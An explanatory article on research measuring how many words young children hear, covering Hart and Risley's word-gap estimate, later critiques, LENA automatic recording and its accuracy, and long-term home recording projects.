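# How many words children hear: recordings, counts and lifetime estimates

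## What is counted, and Hart and Risley's first large estimate

Young children learn to talk from the speech around them, and for several decades researchers have recorded families at home to measure how much they hear. They count the words in a sample of hours, using transcripts or software, and then use the hourly rate to estimate a total for a year or a childhood. The best-known estimate, published by the American researchers Betty Hart and Todd Risley in 1995, is that by age four the children of professional parents had heard about 30 million more words than children whose families lived on welfare. Psychologists have argued over this "word gap" ever since. Other writers have extended this kind of calculation to adolescence, often to compare how much language a child encounters with how much text companies use to train language models.

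Every such total comes out of one multiplication:

total words heard = words per hour × waking hours per day × number of days

The number of days is known, and a guess at a toddler's daily waking hours is unlikely to be off by more than an hour or two. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the words per hour, partly because "heard" can mean several things. A researcher may count only child-directed speech, meaning speech addressed to the child, or may add overheard speech, which is within the child's hearing but meant for someone else. Child-directed speech can mean the mother's words alone, or also those of the father, grandparents, brothers and sisters. Researchers must also decide whether to count television. Each of these choices changes the hourly rate and therefore the final total.

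Words can also be counted as tokens or types. A token is one occurrence of a word and a type is a distinct word, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. The totals here are all token counts.

### Forty-two families in Kansas

Hart and Risley's research grew out of a preschool language program they ran in the 1960s at Turner House, in a poor district of Kansas City, Kansas. They could teach the children new words, but the children's vocabularies did not keep growing faster once the teaching stopped. In *The Early Catastrophe*, a 2003 excerpt from their book published by the American Federation of Teachers, they write that they decided they had to see what happened at home when children were first learning to talk.

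Hart and Risley began observing each child at seven to nine months and continued until the third birthday. For one hour a month, an observer in the home made an audio recording and took notes. Forty-two families stayed to the end, giving 1,318 observations, or about 31 per child. The first results came out after six years of work. Hart and Risley classed 13 families as professional, 23 as working-class (a merger of 10 middle and 13 lower-status families) and six as on welfare. They picked the sample by hand, starting with friends and families they knew from Turner House. They then wrote to parents from birth announcements, preferring those with a telephone and a home of their own because such families were likely to stay put for years.

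The average child heard 2,153 words (tokens) an hour in the professional families, 1,251 in the working-class families and 616 in the welfare families. The parents used 382, 251 and 167 different words (types) an hour, respectively. The ratio of professional to welfare families was 3.5 to 1 in tokens and 2.3 to 1 in types.

It is hard to establish whose words Hart and Risley counted. They wanted to record everything that people did to the children and around them, and in the excerpt they describe the hourly figures as words heard. Dailey and Bergelson, in their review of the field, *Language input to infants of different socioeconomic statuses*, read the figures much more narrowly, as one parent's speech to the child under study. On that reading, Hart and Risley left out what a grandmother said to the child and what the mother said to an older brother. Douglas Sperry, a psychologist who later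 measured the gap again with other recordings, is less sure. He told the podcast Your Parenting Mojo, in *Is the 30 Million Word Gap real?*, that he had read and reread the book but could not tell exactly who was speaking. He said later researchers assumed a single caregiver because most studies of the time counted that way.

In the excerpt, Hart and Risley also list parents' utterances per hour as 487, 301 and 176. Dividing the words per hour by these figures gives 4.4, 4.2 and 3.5 words per utterance, which are believable lengths for a parent talking to a toddler. This fits the narrow reading, that the word counts cover only one caregiver's speech to the child. It doesn't prove that reading, but it remains the sensible working assumption.

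### From one hour a month to four years

Hart and Risley estimated how many words a child hears over a childhood by multiplying their hourly counts by the number of waking hours. They assumed a 14-hour waking day, or 98 hours a week, which they rounded to 100. This gives 5,200 hours a year.

| Group | Words per hour | Words per 100-hour week | Words per 5,200-hour year | Words in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
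| Professional (13 families) | 2,153 | 215,000 | 11.2 million | 45 million |
| Working-class (23 families) | 1,251 | 125,000 | 6.5 million | 26 million |
| Welfare (6 families) | 616 | 62,000 | 3.2 million | 13 million |

The word gap is the difference between the top and bottom of the last column, 32 million, rounded down.

The excerpt's subtitle puts the 30-million-word gap at age three, but the calculation covers four years. Three years at the same rates come to about 34, 20 and 10 million words. *Pathologizing the language and culture of poor children* (Dudley-Marling and Lucas, 2009) quotes nearly the same totals from the book, with more than 30, 20 and 10 million by age three. The gap at three is therefore roughly 20 to 25 million words. Others have made the same mistake about the age, including Dailey and Bergelson, who give the 45 million figure for age three.

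Hart and Risley observed at most 29 of the 48 months in their total. For the first seven to nine months and the entire fourth year, they assumed that children heard words at the average rate. That average may cover a shorter period than the visits did. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, a later Australian study, gives the range of the data behind the extrapolation as 10 to 36 months, and the excerpt's averages for parents' utterances start at 13 months. The constant rate is probably the least worrying assumption, since Sperry, who criticizes the estimate, says that parents' average talkativeness changes little over the early years of language learning.

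One hour a month is about 0.25% of a child's waking time, according to *The Power of Talk* (2016), a report from LENA, the organization behind the automatic recorder of the same name. Over four years, 31 recorded hours have to stand for 20,800. Such a small sample would do little harm if the visits had fallen at random, but by later accounts they typically fell in the early evening, when families talk more than usual. If the visited hour held one and a half times as much talk as an average waking hour, the professional total would drop from 45 to 30 million words, the welfare total from 13 to about 8.5 million, and the gap from 32 to 21 million. The ratio would stay at 3.5 to 1 because every group's total would shrink by the same proportion.

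More seriously, an observer in the room could have distorted the comparison between families, who may react to observers in different ways. Hart and Risley told their assistants not to speak unless spoken to. Sperry suspects that a silent stranger made mothers in a housing project uncomfortable and quiet, while professional parents, who could guess what the study was about, talked more than usual to show their children in a good light. This would inflate the top figure and depress the bottom one, exaggerating the ratio between them. This is conjecture, and Sperry concedes that nobody will ever know for sure. Hart and Risley did try to send African American assistants to African American homes.

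The welfare average comes from only six families and, if the visits were evenly spread, about 190 hours of tape. If one of the six had talked at the working-class rate instead of the welfare average, the group's mean would have risen by about 106 words an hour, or 2.2 million words over four years. All six families were African American, but only one of the 13 professional families was, so the comparison cannot separate class from race.

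Hart and Risley called the result "a first approximation" and left it to future studies to refine. The only explicit bound they gave was that the error could not be so large "that 60,000 words becomes 6,000 or 600,000". The 60,000 is their estimate of the words a child in a welfare family heard in a week. Applied to their estimate of 13 million words by age four, the same bound rules out only totals as far off as 1.3 million or 130 million. Hart and Risley put more trust in the relative differences, which had held up over more than two years of visits. But repeated visits to the same homes can show only that those families kept differing from one another, not that the six welfare households in Kansas City talked the way other poor households did.

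### The same children under three definitions

Sperry, his wife Linda Sperry and their colleague Peggy Miller had worked for decades with transcripts from poor and working-class homes, and Hart and Risley's low figure did not match what they remembered. For *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2019), they counted the words in recordings of 42 children (coincidentally the same number as in Kansas) aged 18 to 48 months. The children lived in five communities: poor Black families in rural Alabama, poor white families in South Baltimore, white working-class families in Indiana and in Chicago, and white middle-class families in Chicago.

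Researchers had made most of these recordings to study how children learn to tell stories. They had typically spent a year or more in a community before recording there, and they chatted with the family as guests. This may have put people at ease, but it could also have prompted talk that would not otherwise have happened. Sperry (2015), in *Listening to all of the words*, the dissertation behind the paper, reports only 157.5 hours of transcripts, which is less than four hours per child, compared with Hart and Risley's 31.

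The dissertation sorted every word by its speaker and intended listener, which let the three researchers count the same tapes under three definitions of what a child hears.

When they counted only what the main caregiver said to the child, the definition closest to Hart and Risley's, they found 1,838 words an hour in Alabama and 1,048 in South Baltimore. The highest figure in the remaining communities was 1,491, according to Bower's *Science News* report, *Huge 'word gap' holding back low-income children may not exist after all*. The Alabama figure is about three times the 616 for Hart and Risley's welfare group, who were also poor and African American, and not far below the 2,153 for their professional families.

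Adding what everyone else in the family said to the child raised the rate by 17 to 58 percent. The rise was largest in Alabama, where the total rate was about 2,900 words an hour.

*It's time to move beyond the word gap*, which the three researchers wrote for Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that counting all speech within earshot raised the caregiver rate by 54 to 210 percent. Bower gives 3,203 words an hour for Alabama under this definition and no more than about 2,500 elsewhere. These figures are not quite consistent, because a rise of 210 percent on even the lowest caregiver rate would give some 3,250 words an hour, well over Bower's maximum for the communities outside Alabama. Bower also describes the 3,203 as overheard words, whereas Sperry and colleagues define the category as all speech around the child. The finding of a large rise is reliable enough, but the exact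 totals are less certain.

By Hart and Risley's multiplication, the Alabama children would have heard 38 million words by age four from their main caregiver, 60 million from everyone who spoke to them, and about 67 million if all speech within earshot is counted. All three estimates come from the same recordings, so the choice of which speech to count can change the total by nearly 30 million words, about the size of the famous gap.

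### Whether overheard speech should count

Golinkoff, Hoff and three other researchers who study parents' speech to children quickly replied in *Language Matters*. They objected first that Sperry and colleagues had no professional families, so they could not have measured the gap that Hart and Risley reported. This is correct, and Sperry, Sperry and Miller grant it in *Language Does Matter*. The objection leaves the 2,153 at the top of the scale untested, but it does not support the 616 at the bottom, which now looks like a poor guide to how low-income families in general talk. In a shorter public reply, *Talking with children matters*, published by Brookings, Golinkoff and colleagues allowed that one could quibble over whether the gap was 30 million words or 25 million.

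They also pointed out that families vary within every income level, and that average amounts of talk can still differ between levels. This is true but incomplete. Sperry and colleagues reply that Alabama and South Baltimore are communities with different habits of talk, and that treating this difference as scatter around a low-income average hides it.

Most of the dispute was about overheard speech. Golinkoff and colleagues hold that young children learn language from speech directed to them and get little or nothing from the rest. To learn from other people's conversation, a toddler has to stop what it is doing, attend to the speakers and work out what they are referring to. A parent who says "juice" while handing over the juice makes this much easier. Part of their evidence is a 2013 study by Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald, who made daylong recordings of 29 children, all 19 months old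 and from low-income Spanish-speaking families. Listeners then separated speech to the child from speech to others. Children who heard more child-directed speech had larger vocabularies and did better on measures of language processing. The amount of overheard speech had no such relation to either. Bergelson et al. (2019) cite several other studies that found the same pattern in a range of communities. Twenty-nine children are too few to rule out a modest benefit from overhearing, and a correlation doesn't show what caused what, but no study has found the opposite pattern in children's everyday surroundings.

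Sperry and colleagues replied that only one of their three definitions included overheard speech, and that their most damaging comparison, 1,838 words against 616, did not involve it. They admitted that they had measured neither the quality of the talk nor what the children went on to learn. They also noted that their children were about two when the recordings began, old enough to get more from other people's conversation than a baby would.

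Golinkoff and colleagues had gone further than the correlations, writing that there were "no data" to show overheard speech helping children who are just breaking into language. Foushee and Srinivasan have since provided some in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024). They tested babies in a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where mothers carry infants on their backs and seldom address them. An earlier study there had found under four minutes an hour of speech to young children, compared with 21 minutes of speech to others. Foushee and Srinivasan showed each infant two pictures, had the mother name one of them, and tracked where the infant looked. For all eight pairs of common nouns, the infants, who were 11 months old on average, looked more at a picture when it was the one named. The infants also recognized greeting terms that adults use only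 with one another, which they can only have learned by overhearing. The experiment shows that overheard speech can help infants learn words, but it doesn't measure how much an overheard word helps compared with one spoken to the child, and a baby on its mother's back is unusually well placed to hear adult conversation.

A count of all speech within earshot is a good measure of how many words a child hears, whether or not the child learns from them. Someone who wants to know how much useful input a child gets will prefer to count child-directed speech, and may not want a count of tokens at all. Golinkoff and colleagues cite work by one of their number, Meredith Rowe, in which the quantity of parents' words at 18 months predicted vocabulary a year later, while at 30 months the variety of words was the better predictor. It is a mistake to compare a rate for all speech with a rate for child-directed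 speech.

Dailey and Bergelson show how much that mistake could matter. They pooled 19 studies of 1,991 children, including Hart and Risley's and Sperry's, and measured the difference between low-income children and the rest as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. The overall difference was 0.41. It was substantial, at 0.69, in the ten studies that counted only child-directed speech, but only 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero, in the nine that counted all speech. Hart and Risley's comparison of professional with welfare families had the largest difference in the collection, 2.46.

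In the ten studies that allowed a comparison in words per hour, low-income children heard 351 fewer words an hour than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 718 fewer to 17 more. Hart and Risley found a difference of 1,537 words an hour between their two extreme groups. Over 20,800 waking hours, a gap of 351 words an hour comes to about 7 million words by age four, with a range from roughly zero to 15 million. A large LENA study separately found a gap of about four million. Averages for low-income groups ran from 275 words an hour in one study to 2,916 in another, so they varied far more between studies than between income groups. Dailey and Bergelson tested other possible causes of this variation, such as the use of video or audio recording, and found no clear effect, though with 19 studies they could easily have missed one.

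Many of the studies that counted all speech used LENA's software and had no one listen to identify who was talking to whom. The software estimates the number of words spoken by all adults near the child, but it cannot distinguish speech addressed to the child from other speech.

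## Automatic counts from daylong recordings

LENA's recorder fits in the front pocket of a child's vest. A parent switches it on when the child wakes, and it runs for up to 16 hours with no researcher in the house. Afterwards, computer software estimates how many words nearby adults spoke, a figure called the adult word count.

The software estimates how many words adults say without recognizing any of them. It first cuts the audio into segments of at least 0.6 seconds and sorts them into eight categories: adult woman, adult man, the child wearing the recorder, another child, overlapping sounds, television and other electronic media, noise, and silence. *A thorough evaluation of the Language Environment Analysis (LENA) system* (Cristia, Lavechin and colleagues, 2020) describes a second check, in which the software tests whether each segment might be silence and sets aside the faint ones.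 A speech-recognition program then picks out the consonants and vowels in only the clear segments of adult speech, and a regression equation converts these sounds into an approximate number of words. The day's count is the total for all these segments.

This procedure leaves out much of what a child hears, including television, adults more than about six to ten feet away, and other children. In the clips that Cristia and colleagues' coders marked by hand, other children produced nearly a fifth of the clear live speech that didn't come from the recorded child. If a mother speaks while a brother shouts or a pan clatters, the software labels the segment as overlap and counts none of her words, so it can miss more speech in a crowded home than in a quiet one. It also counts an adult's words on a phone call the same way as words read to the child from a bedtime story.

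### 329 families in Denver

*The LENA Natural Language Study* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2008) describes how LENA built its main reference sample. LENA advertised around Denver, Colorado, received about 2,000 replies, and chose English-speaking families so that the mothers' education would roughly match that of American women. The children were 2 to 48 months old. Each family recorded one day a month for six months in 2006, and 80 families agreed to continue for up to 32 more months. After the first two sessions, the researchers set the date of each recording in advance, which spread the recordings across the week and kept parents from picking a good day.

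LENA's researchers published the full results in 2017, from 329 families and 3,213 recordings, each trimmed to 12 hours. The recordings total 38,556 hours, about 29 times as much audio as Hart and Risley had. The software counted an average of 12,709 adult words a day, with a standard deviation of 4,274 between families. Adults talked about 19% more around babies of two to four months than around older children, but the count hardly changed with age after that. This supports Hart and Risley's assumption of a constant rate, at least up to age four.

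| Mother's education | Families | Adult words per 12-hour day | Adult words per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 45 | 11,358 | 947 |
| High school | 108 | 12,239 | 1,020 |
| Some college | 92 | 11,969 | 997 |
| College degree | 84 | 14,848 | 1,237 |
| All families | 329 | 12,709 | 1,059 |

Three features of the study would tend to raise the average. The families were volunteers, and Gilkerson and Richards acknowledge that unusually talkative parents may have been more eager to sign up. Mothers without a high school diploma made up 14% of the sample, compared with 22% of American women of childbearing age. For the first three months, the researchers asked families to turn off the television and radio, which gives the software cleaner audio and may encourage conversation.

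LENA's 1,060 words an hour is lower than Hart and Risley's average of about 1,440 across all 42 families. LENA's count ought to be higher, since it includes every adult near the child, while Hart and Risley probably counted one caregiver's speech to the child. Much of the difference must come from the hours recorded. LENA's 12 hours include the quiet middle of the day and naps, when parents left the recorder running nearby. Hart and Risley typically visited in the early evening, when families talk more. If a child slept for two of the 12 hours and nobody spoke nearby during that time, LENA's rate for the waking hours would be about 1,270.

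Over four years, 12,709 words a day come to 18.6 million. Extending the day to 14 hours at the same hourly rate gives 21.7 million, which is between Hart and Risley's totals for welfare and working-class children.

The differences between groups are also much smaller than in Kansas. In the table, mothers with a college degree differ from the other three groups, which are statistically indistinguishable from one another. The researchers put the gap between the most and least educated groups at about 3,000 words a day, or four million by age four, but their own averages give 3,490 words a day, or 5.1 million over four years. Comparing the graduates with everyone else combined gives a gap of about four million.

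The same recordings also yield a gap of 30 million words between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%, regardless of income and education. On a bell curve, the cut-offs for these two groups are 4.1 standard deviations apart. In Denver, that is a difference of about 17,600 words in a 12-hour day, or 20,500 in a 14-hour day. Over four years, 20,500 words a day adds up to about 30 million. So differences as large as Hart and Risley's exist between individual families, but education accounts for only a small part of them.

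### How accurate the count is

LENA's developers checked the software against human transcripts of one hour of audio from each of 70 families. Its word count was 2% too low on average. Its sensitivity (the share of real speech it found) and precision (the share of its labels that were right) were between 68% and 82% for adults and for the child wearing the recorder. The total can be nearly right despite these errors because missed words and wrongly added words cancel out, and because the developers calibrated the estimate to have no overall bias.

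But they had chosen hours with plenty of talk. Lehet, Arjmandi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Circumspection in using automated measures* that when the developers checked two whole days, the count was off by 0.4% in a quiet setting and 27% in a noisy one.

Lehet and colleagues tested LENA on about half an hour of audio from each of 23 families. Listeners marked who was speaking and to whom, counted the words, and compared their labels with LENA's for every tenth of a second. The software missed 33% of adult speech on average, and between 18% and 55% in individual families. Yet its word count was 47% too high on average, with a median of 31%. For one family the count was 17% too low, and for another it was three times the true figure. The largest overcounts came in families where the software most often mistook other sounds for adult speech.

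The errors also depended on who was speaking to whom. The software identified 76% of men's speech to children as adult speech, but only 64% of women's. It mistook 14% of women's speech to children for a child's voice, probably because women tend to raise their pitch when they talk to a small child. These errors matter because women's speech to children made up more than half of all the adult speech in the sample. When the software correctly identified women's speech to children as adult speech, it tended to overcount the words.

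The figure of 47% is probably too pessimistic for a whole day. Nineteen of the 23 children had hearing loss, though parents generally speak to such children at least as clearly as to others. The choice of audio matters more, because most of it came from stretches at the start and end of the day in which LENA had detected adult speech. The sample therefore includes many of the software's false detections and few of the long stretches where it may have missed real talk.

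Cristia and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing short clips at random or at fixed intervals and hiding LENA's labels from the people who coded the clips. They could check word counts in four collections of recordings from the United States, Canada and England. On average, LENA counted one word too few per two-minute clip, or about 30 words an hour, which is 3% of the Denver rate. Its counts for single clips were off by as much as 211 words. LENA also labeled speech poorly. It identified only 32% of women's speech correctly and labeled another 28% as overlap. When two people coded the same audio, the second found 71% of the women's speech that the first had marked.

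A British study of 107 families, *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, compared LENA's counts with transcripts of 64 five-minute excerpts. LENA counted an average of 245 words per excerpt, while the transcripts had 275.

| Test | Audio | Average error in word count | Correlation with human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENA's developers | 70 hours with much talk | 2% too low | 0.92 |
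| Lehet and colleagues | About 30 minutes from each of 23 families | 47% too high | 0.86 |
| British study | 64 five-minute excerpts with much talk | 11% too low | 0.79 |
| Cristia and colleagues | 591 randomly drawn two-minute clips | One word per clip too low | 0.76 |

The correlations are all fairly high, but they show only that LENA's count rises and falls with the true count. A device that always doubled the number of words would still have a perfect correlation. The column of average errors matters more for a lifetime total.

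Random errors mostly cancel out when researchers add up many days. If each daily count were off by 30% at random, the average over a year would be off by less than 2%. A consistent bias, however, would leave the total off by the same percentage as the daily counts. If LENA's counts ran 11% low in Denver, the true four-year total would be 20.8 million words instead of 18.6 million. If they ran 47% high, it would be 12.6 million. An earlier review, summarized by Cristia and colleagues, found an average overcount of 14% across 14 tests, which would make the total 16.3 million. The random clips are the best guide to whole days and suggest a small bias, but they amount to only about 20 hours of audio.

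LENA's counts can also be biased for a particular household. If a mother has a high voice or the kitchen is always noisy, LENA may be wrong in the same direction every day, and recording that family for longer will not correct the error. Such errors may partly cancel across several hundred families, so the Denver average is more reliable than the count for any one child.

### How well one day represents a family

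Even a perfect count of one day's words would be an unreliable basis for estimating a child's yearly total. In Denver, 52 families recorded on two consecutive days, and the two counts correlated at 0.66. For recordings one to four months apart, the correlation was only about 0.4. The average count also fell 12% from the first consecutive day to the second, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, though nobody tested this.

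The British researchers recorded each family on three separate days, for about 15 hours a day. The children were two or three years old and lived in southeast London. LENA counted an average of 17,843 adult words a day, with family averages ranging from about 5,500 to 33,500. Roughly half of the variation was between families and half was between days in the same family. A family's count typically differed by about 3,500 words from one day to another.

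With that split, one recorded day captures about 47% of the lasting variation between families, which is what a researcher wants to measure. Averaging three days raises the figure to about 73%, and ten days to about 90%. These percentages come from the standard formula for the reliability of an average, which assumes that the days are a fair sample of the child's life. The London days were not quite a fair sample, because parents recorded only when the child was not at nursery.

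Single hours vary far more than full days. Only 14% of the variation between hours in the London recordings came from lasting differences between families. By the same formula, these differences would account for about 83% of the variation in averages over 31 randomly chosen hours, a larger share than for three full days. Hart and Risley's 31 monthly visits were therefore a workable number. The problem was the time of day, which more visits at the same hour would not have fixed.

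Day-to-day variation also inflates the 30-million-word gap between the Denver families with the highest and lowest counts. Many of those families recorded only four or five days, so some landed at the top or bottom partly by luck. Correcting for this with the correlation of 0.4 between months would shrink the gap to roughly 26 million words.

About 86% of the mothers in the London sample had degrees, so these families resemble Hart and Risley's professional group more than most of the Denver families do. Hart and Risley's rate implies 30,142 words a day for that group. LENA's count in London was 41% lower, although it covered a longer day and included every adult near the child. The London rate of about 1,180 words an hour is close to the 1,237 for college-educated mothers in Denver. The same software bias could affect both cities, but LENA would have to be missing a very large share of the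 words for the figure of 30,000 to be right.

### A thousand children in twelve countries

*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) uses the broadest LENA dataset so far. The dataset pools 18 existing collections from 12 countries, with more than 40,000 hours of audio. The children were 2 to 48 months old and lived in cities, farming villages and communities that both farm and forage. Their main languages included Spanish, Finnish, Wolof, Vietnamese and Yélî Dnye, which is spoken on an island in Papua New Guinea.

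The researchers counted vocalizations instead of words. For adults, they counted clear, nearby stretches of speech per hour. For children, they counted speech-like sounds, from babbling to full sentences, but not crying or laughing.

Children produced 66 more vocalizations an hour with each year of age. They also produced 27 more an hour for every 100 additional adult vocalizations an hour, and this association grew stronger with age. Children with a language-related diagnosis or risk factor, such as hearing loss or premature birth, vocalized less. The mother's education, the child's sex and growing up with more than one language made no detectable difference to how much the children vocalized or how much adults talked around them.

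The link between adult talk and child speech does not show that one causes the other. Talkative children may draw out more talk from adults, or talkative parents may pass on genes that make their children talkative. LENA's mistakes could also contribute. When the software mistakes a mother's voice for her child's, it inflates the child's count, and it does so most in homes where the mother talks a lot. Bergelson and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed 11 of the collections with a different program, so a quirk of LENA is less likely to explain the whole result.

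The finding on education is harder to reconcile with the Denver result, where homes with college-educated mothers had 24% more adult words than other homes. That difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, while the 2023 estimate is 0.03. A separate analysis of the 206 North American infants also found no effect, so the mix of countries cannot be the whole explanation. Based on earlier reviews, Bergelson and colleagues think the true correlation between social class and all speech around the child is about 0.1. They cite a higher correlation, 0.34, for speech addressed to infants, and Dailey and Bergelson's review also found that the correlation was higher for this kind of speech.

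These recordings cannot be used to calculate a worldwide average of words heard. A vocalization may be a single "no" or a long sentence, and the number of words in it varies with the speaker and the language. Even perfect word counts would be hard to compare across languages, since Finnish often expresses in one word what takes several in English. Bergelson and colleagues also warn that the 18 collections do not represent their countries. The main measure excludes speech from other children, which may be a large part of what toddlers hear in places where siblings and cousins look after them.

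## Annotated and near-complete recordings of children's homes

Unlike LENA's software, a person listening to a recording can write down each word and judge who it was meant for, but listening takes far longer than running the software. Some researchers have therefore annotated only selected parts of many daylong recordings. Two other projects have tried to record nearly everything said in a child's home for years and transcribe much of it.

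### Forty-four babies in Rochester

For the SEEDLingS project, the psychologist Elika Bergelson and her team recorded 44 babies in the Rochester, New York, area from 6 to 17 months of age. Once a month, each baby wore a LENA recorder for a day. On another day that week, researchers set up a camcorder in the main room, put two tiny cameras on the baby's hat or headband, and left for an hour. *A year of nouns from English-learning infants' daily lives* (Kalenkovich, Koorathota and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of about 8,000 hours of recordings. Annotators listened to about 3,000 of those hours and marked 358,300 nouns.

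Annotators marked only nouns for things that can be pictured, such as "shoe" or "coffee", when someone said them clearly near the baby or the baby said them. They skipped most words for people, such as "grandma", and anything from a television in another room, so the corpus can't be used to count all the words a baby heard. Dividing the nouns by the hours gives about 120 an hour, but this is not an average for the day, because annotators covered the full day of audio only at 6 and 7 months. After that they listened to three or four hours of each daylong recording, chosen because people were talking a lot.

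The recordings from 6 and 7 months allow a direct test of short home visits against day-long recordings, since annotators went through all of the audio and video. In *Day by day, hour by hour*, Bergelson, Amatuni and colleagues removed long silences such as naps from the audio, which left about ten hours a day, and compared rates per minute. The video had 2.3 times as many nouns per minute as the audio, and three times as many from mothers. Most of their other measures, such as the number of different nouns and the number of nouns in questions, were also two to four times as high in the video. Fathers' nouns were the exception, with almost no difference. On average, one hour of video had a quarter as many nouns as the whole day of audio.

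Bergelson and colleagues also counted the nouns in audio recorded at the same time of day as the video visit, but on a different date and with no camera in the house. The count was statistically indistinguishable from the video's, so the camera may not explain why the videos had so many nouns. Parents had probably booked the visits for times when the baby would be awake and alert, which is when people talk to babies.

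Any total based on short visits has this problem. If Hart and Risley's visits inflated the word rate by the same factor of 2.3, their four-year total for professional families would fall from 45 million words to about 20 million, and the word gap from 32 million to 14 million. The factor may not apply exactly, because it comes from counts of nouns heard by younger babies, and because Hart and Risley kept an observer in the room. But it was measured, and it is well above the factor of 1.5 assumed earlier for illustration.

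Short visits are more useful for comparing families. Families with more nouns in the video also tended to have more in the audio, although the correlations were moderate, between 0.27 and 0.57 for the ten measures with a detectable link.

### Speech to the child and speech to adults

*What Do North American Babies Hear?* (Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues, 2019) examined whether adults were talking to a child or to another adult. It used one daylong recording from each of 61 homes in four North American cities, with children aged 3 to 20 months. Forty-four of the homes belonged to the SEEDLingS families. Three people judged whether each short clip of adult speech sounded like speech to a child, and the final analysis used 9,599 clips.

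On average, 65% of the adult speech was child-directed, but the share ranged from 17% to 100% across infants. Women produced two to three times as much speech as men. The amount of child-directed speech did not change detectably with age, while adult-directed speech fell by about 45 seconds an hour with each month of age. On the fitted line, the child-directed share rises from about 44% at three months to 90% at 20 months. Bergelson and colleagues suggest that babies who can crawl or walk may wander away from adults' conversations, though they found no matching rise in silence or distant speech as the children got older.

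The same study gives averages of 11.4 minutes an hour of child-directed speech and 7.3 minutes of adult-directed speech. Multiplying these by a child's waking hours would greatly overestimate the daily total, because the researchers drew their clips only from conversations in which LENA had detected at least ten stretches of adult speech, which left out the quiet parts of the day. They state that this method cannot measure how much speech a child hears over a day. It is better suited to comparing kinds of speech, such as women's and men's.

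Random clips avoid this bias. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024) used them for 69 children under three from five language groups: North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal and Yélî Dnye. Annotators transcribed all the speech they could hear in about half an hour of clips per child, including speech from other children, and then marked who each utterance was meant for.

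The children heard an average of 3.7 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 10.1 minutes addressed to adults. The amount addressed to them was a third of the 2019 figure, and it made up 27% of the two kinds combined, compared with 65% in 2019. Differences in population cannot explain all of this, since children in every language group, including North American English, heard more speech addressed to adults than to them. The random clips included the quiet hours, which must explain part of the gap. The definition explains another part, because the 2019 annotators counted anything that sounded like speech to a child, even if the listener was a sister or the dog, while Bunce and colleagues counted only speech addressed to the child wearing the recorder.

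Among individual children, speech addressed to the child ranged from zero to 10 minutes an hour in the clips, and adult-directed speech ranged from zero to 39 minutes. Half an hour from a single day is weak evidence about an individual child, so much of this range may be chance. When a second annotator checked one minute of each recording, most disagreements arose because one person marked silence or overlapping talk where the other heard a single speaker. Disagreements about whom an utterance was addressed to were less common. The number of people present made a large difference. Children in the Yélî Dnye sample had an average of six other talkers present in a clip, compared with fewer than two for the North American children, and they heard almost two and a half times as much adult-directed speech.

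Converting these figures from minutes to words requires an assumption about how fast people talk. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for English conversation, the children would hear about 550 words an hour addressed to them and 1,500 addressed to adults. The sum is roughly double LENA's Denver rate of 1,060. It should be somewhat higher, because the annotators included other children's speech and talk that overlapped with other sounds, both of which LENA leaves out. The conversion is rough, particularly across languages with longer or shorter words.

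### One family under the ceiling microphones

All of these studies sample a few days. In the mid-2000s Deb Roy, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to record nearly everything in his own home. *The Human Speechome Project*, the 2006 paper on the design, describes a network of ceiling cameras and microphones that would record his son for three years.

According to *Wag the Dog*, an article that retells Roy's 2011 TED talk, the system ran for 8 to 10 hours a day and collected 250,000 hours of audio and video. Nine hours a day for three years covers only about 9,900 hours of the boy's life, so that total would require about 25 cameras and microphones running at once.

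The team could not transcribe all of the recordings. Speech recognition at the time could not handle them, and the team built its own transcription tool, MIT Media Lab's *BlitzScribe*. *The Birth of a Word*, a thesis from the project, covers the part the team annotated, from 9 to 24 months of age, and puts the total for that part at more than 8 million words. Roy, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting the birth of a spoken word*, used the project's recordings to study how the boy's experience of a word related to when he learned to say it.

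Eight million words over 15 months is about 530,000 a month, or 17,500 a day. With 8 to 10 hours recorded each day, that is roughly 1,750 to 2,200 words an hour. This is close to Hart and Risley's rate for professional families, although their figure probably covered only one caregiver's speech to the child.

As an estimate of what the boy heard, 17,500 words a day has errors in both directions. It is too low because it leaves out everything he heard outside the home or the recorded hours. If he was awake for 12 hours and people talked at the same rate throughout, the daily total would be between 21,000 and 26,000. The 17,500 average also includes any days that the team did not record or transcribe. But the transcripts include the boy's own words, which should be subtracted from a count of what he heard.

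The larger problem is that this is one household, so even a perfect count for this boy would be weak evidence about the average child. His father, an MIT professor, had designed the study and knew that his speech to his son was the data. Few families are likely to talk exactly as they otherwise would under those conditions.

### Fifteen homes for a thousand days

The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University repeated Roy's approach in more homes, but with automatic transcription. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 homes with 17 infants, mostly in New Jersey. Cameras and microphones in the main living areas ran for 12 to 14 hours a day between 2022 and 2025, for a median of 944 days per home.

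Nobody could listen to 1.18 million hours of recordings, so software had to find the speech near each infant. It worked through the recordings one minute at a time:

1. A speech detector picked out the minutes in which anyone was talking.
2. GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, looked at one frame per camera from each likely minute and answered whether a baby was in view.
3. The software combined these answers with those for the neighboring minutes and chose the room where the infant most probably was.
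4. WhisperX, a speech-recognition program, transcribed the recording from that room with the strongest speech signal.

The researchers have finished this work for eight children. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech and 6 to 27 million words per child. Each "hour of speech" is 60 one-minute clips with some talk in them, so much of it may be silence. The dataset paper's figures work out to speech near the infant in 23% of the recorded time in one home and 60% in another.

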